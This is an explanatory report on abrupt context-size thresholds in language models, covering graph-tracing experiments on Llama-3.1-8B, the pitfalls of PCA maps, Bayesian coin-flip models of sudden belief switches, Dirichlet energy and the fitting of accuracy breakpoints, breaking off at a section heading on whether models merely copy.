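# Abrupt Context-Size Thresholds in Language Models: When More Examples Suddenly Change Representations and Behavior

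## What a context threshold is, and the background needed to study one

A context threshold is a prompt length around which a language model's behavior, or its internal encoding of words, changes much faster than it does at shorter or longer prompts. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same while the prompt grows. Researchers have reported such thresholds in word puzzles, in sequences of coin flips, in small models trained on artificial data, and in chat models that take on a persona after enough examples, though they dispute how many of the jumps are real. A developer who tests a model on short prompts learns little about its behavior on long ones if that behavior switches somewhere in between.

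Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed sixteen ordinary words (apple, bird, car, egg and so on) on a four-by-four grid. They generated strings of words by starting on any word and repeatedly stepping to a random neighbor above, below, left or right, writing down each word along the way. The resulting string looks like nonsense to anyone who cannot see the grid. They fed these strings to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, and recorded how much probability it gave to neighbors of the last word. A guess spread evenly over the sixteen words would score about 19%, since a word has three neighbors on average. The model predicts poorly at first, but its accuracy climbs quickly past a certain amount of context. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, repeated the experiment with walks of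 1,400 words and measured an accuracy of about 90% after roughly the first thousand.

### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. Each of the sixteen grid words is exactly one token, so the walk and the prompt have the same length in tokens. Llama-3.1-8B turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes these vectors through 32 layers, each of which adds something to them. This running total is called the residual stream. The numbers at any stage are called activations, and a token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

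Two kinds of components add to the vector at each position. One transforms each position's vector separately. The other, the attention head, moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted mix of the information at those positions to the current vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, 1,024 in all.

Attention in these models runs only backward, so the vector for the third "apple" in a walk stays the same however long the walk continues. The vector for the ninetieth "apple" differs from it because more text comes before it. To study how a representation changes with context, researchers therefore compare later occurrences of a word with earlier ones, usually after averaging over a stretch of text. Backward-only attention also lets a single pass over a 1,400-token prompt yield a prediction at every context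 size from 1 to 1,400.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a mechanism now known as the induction circuit, in which two kinds of attention head work together. A previous-token head copies into each position information about the token before it. When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to the positions that followed earlier "apples" and raises the probability of the tokens found there, such as "bird". On a grid walk this rule always gives a valid neighbor, which is why it will matter so much to the argument over what the model has learned.

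All of this machinery gets its weights from pretraining, in which developers adjust them on a very large body of text so that the model predicts the next token well. Pretraining gives "apple" its usual associations with fruit and other foods. These associations are its pretrained meaning, as opposed to the role a prompt gives it, such as "the word between bird and house". The weights stay fixed after training, but the predictions still depend heavily on the prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) defines in-context learning as the ability to use information in a prompt or sequence without updating the model's parameters (its weights).

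Experimenters can measure this ability by checking whether a model predicts the five-hundredth token of a document better than the fiftieth. They can also put worked examples of a task, called shots, in the prompt and check whether accuracy rises with the number of shots. Context size can therefore be counted in tokens or in examples. Kapl and colleagues warn that the two measurements are related but distinct, and may depend on different mechanisms. Their results also show that, even without a threshold, a score at one context size can be a poor guide to the score at another. A model they built by repeatedly duplicating layers during training predicted the start of documents worse than a conventional model did, matched it at around position 1,000, and did better after that.

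### Pictures of representations and how they mislead

Points in 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers usually apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the points differ most. In the grid experiment, the researcher first averages each of the sixteen words' activations at a late layer over a recent stretch of the prompt, the last 50 tokens in the main procedure of Park and colleagues and the last 200 in Arditi's replication. The researcher then subtracts the mean of the sixteen resulting vectors from each one and finds the unit vector *w* that maximizes the variance of the projections *w·x*, where *x* is a centered vector. This *w* is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. (These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix,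 and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.) Plotting the words by their positions along the first two components gives a flat map, and for a long walk the words sit on it roughly as they do on the hidden grid.

Sixteen points can differ along at most fifteen independent directions, so a two-dimensional map of this kind drops up to thirteen, and those can matter. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives an example from a different kind of data about a language model. A cluster of spacing tokens that was clear under another plotting method vanished from a plot of the first three components, and the information separating it seems to lie in the fourth component and beyond. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, ran the walk experiment on other graphs and got one map that looks like a three-dimensional shape squashed flat.

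PCA can also fill a map with variation that is irrelevant to the question being studied. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, recorded activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 85 prompts about contradictions and paradoxes. At layer 12, the first component accounted for 92.2% of the variance, but it was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the activation vectors. When Lee scaled all vectors to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1%. The maps showed no clean clusters at any of the four depths Lee plotted, yet a simple linear classifier could tell coherent statements from incoherent ones at layer 18 with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.50.

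Worse, PCA can produce patterns that are not in the data. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a demonstration by the neuroscientist Shinn that PCA can produce wave-like components from signals that vary smoothly in time or space, even if nothing oscillates. Representations averaged over overlapping windows of a growing prompt also vary smoothly, so a curve traced by a word across context sizes is weak evidence of any underlying structure.

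PCA can also make a gradual change look like a threshold, because it ranks components by how much variance they explain. Suppose the grid-shaped part of the variance grows steadily from 5 units to 20 as the prompt lengthens, while some unrelated variation stays at 12. A researcher who recomputes the components at each context size will find no grid in the leading components until the grid's variance passes 12, when it will appear there rather suddenly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such visualizations have pitfalls, and they also use the full vectors to measure how close neighboring words lie.

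### Jumps, kinks and steep rises

A context threshold is a context size *N* around which a measured quantity *f(N)*, such as accuracy or the distance between two representations, changes much faster than it does before or after. This definition is deliberately loose so that it covers curves of quite different shapes.

In a jump, *f* changes from one value to another without passing through the values in between. In a kink, *f* is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly at one point. In a steep but smooth rise, the slope increases gradually and then decreases gradually, so any point called "the" threshold, such as the point halfway up the curve, is a convention.

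Physicists classify phase transitions in a similar way. They track an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the phases. For iron, it is the magnetization, which is zero above a critical temperature and grows continuously from zero as the iron cools below it. This transition is second-order because the magnetization has a kink at the critical temperature but no jump. Boiling is first-order because the density of water drops abruptly as it turns to steam. The numbering refers to derivatives of the free energy, which describe the state of the material. Density and magnetization both come from first derivatives, so a jump in either makes the transition first-order, while a kink produces a jump only in the second derivative.

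When this analogy is applied to language models, context size replaces temperature, and accuracy or some other measured quantity serves as the order parameter. A "first-order" transition is then a jump in that quantity, and a "second-order" transition is a kink. But in physics, true jumps and kinks arise only in systems with an enormous number of interacting parts. In small systems, such as a grid of sixteen words, they are smoothed out. Context also comes in whole tokens, so no experiment can measure between token 200 and token 201 to check whether the curve is broken there. Averaging can hide jumps too, because if every walk jumps at a different length, the average over walks rises smoothly.

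The vocabulary in the literature is looser than this, and the grid experiment shows how loose. Park and colleagues describe a "sudden" reorganization, then a breakpoint "reminiscent of a second-order phase transition", which would be a kink, and elsewhere in the same paper an "abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance, which would be a jump. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, call the same finding a "sharp phase transition" and go on to fit their own data from this task with a formula that has no break of any kind:

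*p(N) = p₀ + (q − p₀) · σ(b + γN^(1−α))*

Here *p₀* is the accuracy before the change and *q* is the accuracy after it. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two competing hypotheses, into a probability. The starting log-odds of the new hypothesis is *b*, which is negative if that hypothesis starts out less likely. γ sets how much each token counts as evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later tokens count for less. Accuracy is halfway between *p₀* and *q* when the log-odds reach zero, at the transition point *N\** = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

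As a made-up example, if accuracy goes from 20% to 90%, with *b* = −5, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, then *N\** is 100 tokens. The formula gives about 25% accuracy at 25 tokens, 55% at 100 and 85% at 225. This rise looks sudden on an axis that runs to 10,000 tokens, but gradual on one that ends at 300. An S-shaped curve can reasonably be called a threshold because most of the change happens in a fairly narrow range, but it doesn't show that the change is discontinuous.

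Plenty of learning from context shows no threshold, even in the loose sense. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested whether models could work out altered rules of arithmetic from 0 to 512 examples. GPT-5's accuracy rose steadily and leveled off at around 32 examples. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights, went from 17.4% with no examples to 19.4% with eight, and was still at 19.4% with 64. An abrupt change can also be a decline. Llama3 8B improved to 32.7% and then got sharply worse after 128 examples.

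### Context size and three other quantities

Sharp changes also appear when researchers vary a model's training or size. These are easily confused with context thresholds because papers use the same terms ("emergence", "phase transition", "in-context learning") for all of them. This report is about context size at inference, when someone uses the finished model. The weights don't change during inference, so in the grid walk they are the same at token 100 and token 1,000.

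A threshold in training steps differs from a context threshold because every training step changes the model's weights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes small models trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Early in training, the models give every symbol equal probability. Later they predict from how often each symbol appears in the prompt, and then they rapidly switch to predicting from which symbol tends to follow which. The ability to learn from context thus appears suddenly during training, but this doesn't establish how much context the trained model needs.

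A "threshold" on this axis may also be just a score the experimenter chose. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports when OLMo-2-7B, a model with published training checkpoints, reached chosen scores on several in-context tasks. It passed 85% on a copying measure after 11 billion training tokens, and 15% on exactly generating combinations absent from the prompt after 3,586 billion. Both token counts come from smooth fitted curves, which can cross a chosen score without ever speeding up.

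The variety of the training data can matter as much as its amount. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained small models on sequences from between 4 and 2,048 different Markov chains and tested them on new ones. At a fixed point in training, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains grew, then dropped abruptly at around 64. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces one such threshold to a race between memorization and generalization. Greater variety slows memorization but barely changes how quickly the circuit that generalizes forms.

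The term "emergence" became familiar in the field through model size. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning first emerged in models with around 100 billion parameters, and the required size has kept shrinking as methods improved. The grid experiment fits that trend, since Park and colleagues found similar results in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.

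## Random coin flips or a repeating pattern: the simplest switch

Suppose someone reads out "heads, tails, heads, tails", and a listener wonders whether the flips come from a fair coin or a fixed repeating pattern. The listener starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for the pattern. Every new flip fits the pattern and adds the same amount of evidence for it. But the listener's belief in it stays near zero for a while, then rises almost to certainty within a few flips. This is the simplest model of a context threshold, and it requires no abrupt change in the underlying process.

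### How steady evidence produces a sudden switch

A fair coin gives each flip a probability of 1/2, and the pattern gives the flip it prescribes a probability of 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers. Each matching flip therefore doubles the odds on the pattern. In logarithms, doubling means adding ln 2, or about 0.69:

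*log-odds after N flips = ln(1/1000) + N ln 2 ≈ −6.91 + 0.69N*

This is a straight line that crosses zero at *N\** = 6.91/0.69, or about 10 flips. The S-shape appears only when the function σ turns log-odds back into a probability, because σ is nearly flat when one hypothesis is far ahead and steep when the two are close. A belief of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2 and a belief of 90% to +2.2. The line covers the 4.4 between them in about 6 flips.

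The prior odds play no part in the calculation of the width. A more skeptical listener, starting at 1 to 1,000,000, switches ten flips later but just as fast:

| Matching flips | Belief in the pattern, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Belief in the pattern, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 11% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 89% | 0.8% |
| 17 | 99% | 12% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
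| 23 | 99.99% | 89% |

Most evidence is less tidy. If the pattern holds only 90% of the time, a matching flip adds ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the log-odds and a mismatch subtracts ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. When the pattern really is the source of the flips, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 per flip. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two hypotheses:

*D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))*

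Here *P* is the hypothesis that generates the examples, *Q* is the alternative, and the sum is over the possible outcomes *x*. When *P* is the strict pattern and *Q* is the coin, *D* is ln 2. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives a different number, the average evidence for the coin when the coin generates the examples. For a strict pattern, this number is infinite because a single wrong flip rules the pattern out.

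If *b* is the starting log-odds, the switch comes at around *N\** = −*b*/*D*, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*D* examples. For the 90% pattern, these are 19 and 12 flips. Weaker evidence therefore makes the switch later and more gradual, while a stronger prior only makes it later.

### When later examples count for less

So far, the hundredth flip has counted as much as the first. Language models seem to get less and less out of each further example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this by multiplying the accumulated evidence, γ*N*, by a discount of *N*^(−α). The log-odds become *b* + γ*N*^(1−α), as in the curve fitted to the grid walks. They reach zero when *N*^(1−α) = −*b*/γ, which puts the transition point at

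*N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))*

When α = 0, the formula gives the earlier result. When *b* = −6.9, γ = 0.69 and α = 0.5, the ratio −*b*/γ is still 10, but the formula squares it, so the switch moves from 10 examples to 100. The hundredth example adds only about 0.035 to the log-odds, a twentieth of what the first added.

The rise is also much slower in absolute terms, from 10% belief at about 46 examples to 90% at about 174. Its width now depends on the strength of the prior. Doubling *b* to −13.8 moves the switch from 100 examples to 400 and doubles the width from about 127 examples to 255. *N\** is also very sensitive to the exponent. With the original *b*, changing α from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the switch from 100 examples to 316.

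The discount is an assumption based on earlier findings about how models' predictions improve with context. Under Bayes' rule, an ideal observer would count every independent flip in full. The formula comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), where *N* counts training steps and the switch is between two strategies that a small model learns. Researchers have since fitted the context-size version to personas and to competing word graphs.

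### The coin-flip experiments

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models nearly the same problem the listener faced. They mainly tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that was no longer publicly available by January 2024, but also gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and several older models.

In a judgment task, the prompt showed a list of coin flips and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had generated it. The researchers lengthened the list and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer "random". In a generation task, the prompt asked for flips and already contained some repetitions of a pattern such as heads-tails-tails. The researchers added up the probability the model gave to continuations that kept repeating the pattern. Of the 64 possible six-flip continuations, only 3 do, one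 for each point at which the cycle can start.

In the judgment task, text-davinci-003 gave "random" a high probability for short lists. Past a certain length, which varied by pattern, it quickly shifted to giving "non-random" a high probability. In the generation task, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct went from producing random-looking flips to repeating the pattern with near certainty. The researchers' plots for heads-tails-tails show this change as the context grows from 6 flips to 18, close to where the listener with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would switch. However, text-davinci-003 changed more gradually on the longer patterns in the generation task, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct switched clearly from "random" to "non-random" on only some patterns in the judgment task.

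Two checks make these results more convincing. When the researchers gave text-davinci-003 long lists of truly random flips, its average probability of answering "random" settled at around 0.6, whereas for the patterns it fell almost to zero, so length alone doesn't explain the switch. They also added long runs of "heads, tails" after multiple-choice exam questions to test whether any repetitive text would make the model continue the repetition. In most cases, the model kept a high probability of returning to the question, even after hundreds of tokens.

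The oldest models are harder to interpret. Most showed no switch. The smallest, text-ada-001, had S-shaped curves that turned at about 50 flips for every pattern, but a response to length alone would also produce such curves.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sharp curves as a sign that the model selects one hypothesis rather than averaging the two. Averaging weights each hypothesis's predictions by its probability, whereas selection uses only the more probable hypothesis, so the output jumps when the two probabilities cross. The paper also describes an intermediate rule, which raises each hypothesis's probability to a power τ before weighting. This multiplies the log-odds by τ, which leaves the crossing point unchanged but shortens the rise from 10% to 90% from about 6 flips to 6/τ.

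I'd expect the shape alone to decide little here.

 

Averaging looks gradual in the paper's illustration because the pattern starts at a probability of 25%, which is too high for an initial plateau. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, averaging also produces a long plateau followed by a steep rise. The width of the rise better distinguishes averaging from selection. Each flip can at most double a hypothesis's odds against a fair coin, so exact averaging against a fair coin needs at least 6.3 flips to get from 10% to 90%. A faster rise would point to selection.

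That limit assumes that the model treats random flips as coming from a fair coin, which wasn't quite true of GPT-3.5. Like people, text-davinci-003 avoided long runs when generating random flips. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance that each flip of a random coin will differ from the last. A heads-tails pattern then gains only ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 per flip and, with the same prior, takes over after 13 or 14 flips. An unbroken run of heads gains 0.92 per flip and takes over after about 8. Such differences could be one reason the switching point varied between patterns.

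### Newer models and biased coins

Bigelow and colleagues repeated the judgment task on open models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Tulu 2. They found a sharp switch in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better-rated of two answers. The curves were fairly flat for smaller models and for large models without this training. Preference training may have affected how well the models answer questions about randomness, rather than how they weigh evidence.

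Studies of newer models have used biased coins, for which the same reasoning predicts no threshold. A listener who considers every bias equally likely estimates the chance of heads as (1 + *h*)/(2 + *n*) after *h* heads in *n* flips. If every flip is heads, the estimate rises fastest at the start, going from 50% to 67% after one flip, 80% after three and 92% after ten. A sudden switch requires distinct hypotheses, and the one that ends up most probable must start out much less probable than the alternative.

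Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and other open models. All of them started out favoring heads. Three example flips improved their estimates considerably, though even 100 didn't remove the error in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attribute the errors more to poor priors than to faulty updating. In another test, the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through, and the models gave less weight to older flips. In the best fit for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each new flip multiplies the weight of earlier ones by 0.88, so a flip from ten steps back keeps 28% of its weight. For the version trained to follow instructions, the factor is 0.47, which leaves such a flip with almost no weight. A sensible observer who suspected that the coin had changed would also discount old flips.

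In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on sequences of 100 flips. The smaller models often updated too little, while the larger ones often pushed their predictions too far toward 0 or 1.

### The objection that language models are not Bayesian

An ideal Bayesian cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction. After seven matching flips, a listener who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 gives the pattern a probability of 11.3%. The next flip has a 55.7% chance of matching, which would raise that probability to 20.4%. If it doesn't match, the probability drops to zero. The average over the two outcomes is 0.557 × 20.4%, or 11.3% again. The listener's belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. It can still switch suddenly, because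 the listener didn't know in advance that the flips would keep matching.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a version of this property. They showed 50 coin flips to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models, let them generate more, and compared the results with a reference Bayesian model. If a model is Bayesian and the order of the flips carries no information, the flips it generates later should have the same average as the next one it generates. Most models passed on continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent on continuations of 100 flips. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

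The long continuations are the weaker part of this evidence because small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues make this point and so give more weight to short continuations. The failures with normally distributed numbers, which occurred on continuations half as long as the data, are harder to attribute to accumulated errors.

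Their test also doesn't carry over directly to repeating patterns, where order matters. If a perfect Bayesian has just seen tails and thinks a fair coin and a repeating "heads, tails" pattern are equally likely, it predicts heads with a probability of 75% for the next flip and 25% for the one after, so it would fail a test that requires the two probabilities to be equal.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, since reordering the same examples changes their predictions. They measure the size of the deviation with the KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the model's. This is the average extra loss per observation, where loss is higher when the model gave less probability to what came next. After 256 binary symbols, the divergence was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits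 for the 14B version, with 1% uniform guessing mixed into the predictions. These losses are small, since a single matching flip in the listener's problem carries a full bit of evidence. But an ideal observer has little left to learn by symbol 256, so a small error there is weak evidence of how a model behaves during a switch near flip 10.

Another reply is that the violations may be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers left in the context. The average distribution of answers drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This is nearly the reverse of what Falck and colleagues saw with coins, where the violations appeared late, but Falck and colleagues' models started with 50 observations. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is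 necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions, including which prior the model learned in training. A weakness of this defense is that a researcher who can choose the prior after seeing the behavior can make many curves look Bayesian.

A language model can show this threshold without using Bayes' rule. When there are two candidates for the next word, the model computes a score for each and applies σ to the difference between the scores. Any mechanism that raises this difference steadily from a low starting point will produce the same S-shaped curve. An induction circuit would do so if its contribution grew as matches accumulated, even if it didn't represent the coin or the pattern as a hypothesis.

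## Graph tracing: word representations come to match a graph given in context

In the coin-flip experiments, researchers could observe only a model's answers. Graph tracing also lets them observe how the model encodes each word as the prompt grows. The words in the prompt are the nodes of a hidden graph, and the model must predict a neighbor of the current word. Park and colleagues, whose four-by-four grid opened this report, found that the encoding comes to match the graph shortly before the predictions improve, though the timing is harder to establish than the match.

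### The graphs and the prompts

Besides the square grid, Park and colleagues used a ring, where every word has two neighbors, and a honeycomb of hexagons. They took their main measurements on a grid of 16 words, a ring of 10 and a honeycomb of 30. A grid prompt is a random walk, but for the ring they drew random pairs of neighbors and listed them one after another, so only about half the steps in a ring prompt show which words are neighbors. For example, the sequence "apple, banana, orange, onion" is evidence that apple neighbors banana and that orange neighbors onion, but not that banana neighbors orange.

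The grid words have no obvious connection with one another. The ring words are all fruits and vegetables, but their order on the ring has nothing to do with that. A separate experiment used weekdays, which already have a strong order. These experiments resemble earlier studies in which people saw pictures in an order set by a walk on a hidden graph. Brain scans showed a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal–entorhinal region, which is involved in memory and navigation.

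The researchers averaged each word's activations over a 50-token stretch, or over the whole prompt if it was shorter. Because that stretch can miss a word, they ran as many prompts as the graph had words, starting each on a different word. Some words still appear more often than others, because a long walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbors. On the grid, 50 steps include about four visits to each of the four inner words and about two to each corner.

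### What the maps look like

Park and colleagues plotted the averaged vectors from layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B along their first two principal components, after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. Over that range, the sixteen words come to form a recognizable grid, and the ring words form a ring.

The representations also change with depth, with early layers still partly reflecting pretrained meaning and later layers mostly reflecting the graph. At layer 6, apple and orange sit close together on the ring map, as one might expect of two fruits. By layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions in the prompt's graph, and this is clearer with a longer prompt.

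The grid on the map is slightly irregular, with words spaced more widely in the middle than around the edge. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting the inner words more often. Their mathematics suggests a second reason, discussed below.

### Measuring the match with Dirichlet energy

A map can mislead, so the researchers also measured how close neighboring words lie in the full 4,096 dimensions. Their measure is the Dirichlet energy:

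*E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²*

Here *h_i* is the averaged vector of word *i*, and *A_ij* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbors and 0 if they are not. The energy is thus the sum of squared distances between neighbors. (Summing over all *i* and *j* counts each link twice. The calculations below count it once, which changes nothing but the scale.)

For example, the graph could be the path apple–bird–milk, with a single number as each word's vector. If apple is at 0, bird at 3 and milk at 1, the energy is (0 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² = 13. Bird is at one end, although it is in the middle of the path. If bird and milk swap places, the energy drops to (0 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² = 5. Apple and milk are now farther apart, but their distance doesn't count because they aren't neighbors.

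The energy also falls when the words simply move closer together. Halving all three numbers cuts it from 5 to 1.25 without changing the arrangement, and putting all the words at the same point cuts it to zero. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* by dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, neighbors or not. In the example, that sum is 14 before and after the swap, so the normalized energy falls from 0.93 to 0.36. Shrinking the whole arrangement doesn't change the normalized energy.

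In Park and colleagues' plots for layers 18 and 30, the energy falls as the context grows but never reaches zero, so the words don't collapse onto one point. The researchers also standardized the vectors, which removes overall shrinking, and found similar but noisier curves. On the ring, though, the scale of the Llama-3.1-8B plot runs from 0.02 to 0.10 before standardization and only from 0.205 to 0.235 after it. Much of the original fall may therefore have come from all the words drawing together, although standardization also amplifies noise.

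Kowalyshyn and colleagues found no fall in another normalized version of the energy. On a 16-word ring, it went from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076. Lower values mean closer neighbors, yet they present this result as geometry and behavior moving together. Randomly placed points would average about 1.07, so neighbors were somewhat closer than chance at both lengths. The ring on their map still went from partial to clear. Both results can hold because the map shows only two directions, while the energy adds up all of them. A ring can become prominent in two directions while the rest of the space stays as it was.

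### Why low energy draws the graph

Park and colleagues propose that the model in effect minimizes this energy as it processes the context. They support this with a theorem about what PCA would show if it did.

Suppose again that each word gets a single number, and fix the scale by requiring the squares of the numbers to add up to 1. The assignment with the lowest energy gives every word the same number, so it has zero energy and does not distinguish the words. The second assignment has the lowest energy among those at right angles to the first, which are those whose numbers sum to zero. On the apple–bird–milk path, it is (0.71, 0, −0.71), with an energy of 1. The third is (0.41, −0.82, 0.41), with an energy of 3. (These assignments are the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which has each word's number of neighbors on the diagonal and −1 for each link.) Using the second and third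 assignments as coordinates gives a drawing called the spectral embedding. It is a V with bird at the bottom for the path, a circle for a ring, and a grid for a square grid.

The theorem states that if a set of word vectors has the lowest possible energy while keeping a minimum spread in several directions, its first two principal components are exactly the coordinates of the spectral embedding. Without the minimum spread, the lowest-energy solution would put every word at the same point.

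The proof is short. Any set of vectors can be split into patterns *u_k* across the words, all at right angles to one another and each with a strength *σ_k*. The total energy is then a weighted sum:

*E(H) = Σ σ_k² E(u_k)*

where *H* is the matrix of all the word vectors. The cheapest arrangement makes every strength as small as the condition allows and gives the greatest strength to the pattern with the lowest energy, the next greatest to the next pattern, and so on. The strongest pattern is therefore the one that treats all words alike. PCA removes it by subtracting the mean, which leaves the second and third patterns as the first two components.

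To test the prediction, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each measured component and the matching coordinate of the spectral embedding, where 1 is a perfect match. The cosines were 0.950 and 0.954 for the grid, 0.942 and 0.930 for the ring, and 0.745 and 0.755 for the honeycomb. Two random patterns over sixteen words would average about 0.2. The squared cosine, which is the share of a component that lies along the predicted direction, is about 90% for the grid but only 56% for the honeycomb. The ring figures come from layer 10, which they chose because the ring was visible there, while the grid and honeycomb figures come from the last layer.

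The theorem also offers an explanation for the irregular grid. For four words in a row, the energy-minimizing positions are proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is 0.77 and the outer gaps are 0.54. Low energy alone would therefore produce a grid that is wider in the middle, even if the walk visited every word equally often. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) develops a fuller theory in which representations converge both over the context and from layer to layer. This convergence favors patterns that vary smoothly across the graph. This bias accounts for maps that are right overall but distorted locally, and for an energy that declines without reaching zero.

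By the theorem, if a model minimizes the energy, the map will look like the graph. We can't infer from such a map that the model minimizes anything, because simpler processes, which the next section covers, produce the same picture.

### The accuracy curve and its breakpoint

The behavioral measure is rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to valid next words:

*accuracy(N) = Σ p(w | w₁, …, w_N), summed over the neighbors w of w_N*

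If the graph contains the chain apple–car–bird–water and the current word is car, the score is the probability of apple plus the probability of bird. A model that assigns 45% to each word scores the same as one that assigns 90% to apple and 0% to bird, so a high score doesn't require predicting all of a word's neighbors.

The early part of the curve also mixes two kinds of learning. At the start of the prompt, the model has no evidence that only sixteen words will appear, so it spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. On the grid, the curve can rise from near zero to about 19% just from the model learning which words occur, and any further rise requires learning which words follow which.

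Plotted against the logarithm of the context size, accuracy climbs slowly at first and then much faster. Park and colleagues fit this with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, *N\**:

*accuracy(N) = a + s₁ ln N, up to N\**

*accuracy(N) = a + s₁ ln N\* + s₂ ln(N/N\*), beyond N\**

The slope *s₂* is greater than *s₁*, and each doubling of the context beyond the breakpoint adds *s₂* ln 2 to the accuracy. The fitted breakpoint is 25.58 examples for the 16-word grid and 12.86 for the 10-word ring. The same two phases appear on grids of up to 361 words and rings of up to 1,000, and the breakpoint comes later on larger graphs.

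The breakpoints are less precise than their decimals imply. Fitting two joined lines gives a breakpoint for any curve that bends upward, even one without a kink. The breakpoint also marks where the fast climb begins, before most of it has happened. Kowalyshyn and colleagues instead fit an S-shaped curve and use its midpoint, which places the transition for their 16-word ring near 200 tokens.

### Which comes first

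Park and colleagues report that the energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to climb rapidly, for all three graphs in each of the five models they tested. They conclude that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions.

The order is consistent across their plots, but the averaging makes it hard to interpret. Both breakpoints fall within the first 50 tokens, when the averaging window is still filling up, so each extra token increases the number of activations being averaged. Averaging more activations cancels out more of the random variation between them, which can lower the energy even if the model has learned nothing about the graph. Using a fixed number of occurrences per word would better separate the effect of averaging from that of learning. In his replication, Ransome averaged each word's last four occurrences, or all of them if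 there were fewer, and found the maps more stable.

The maps also change more slowly than the energy. On the 16-word grid, accuracy starts to climb quickly at about 26 tokens, but the grid on the map is still taking shape between 200 and 1,400 tokens. In Kowalyshyn and colleagues' ring experiment, the map showed only part of the ring at 200 tokens. The graph therefore becomes clear on the map well after predictions have begun to improve. If a change in representation does come before that improvement, it is subtler than the one visible on the map.

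### Whether the model could simply be copying

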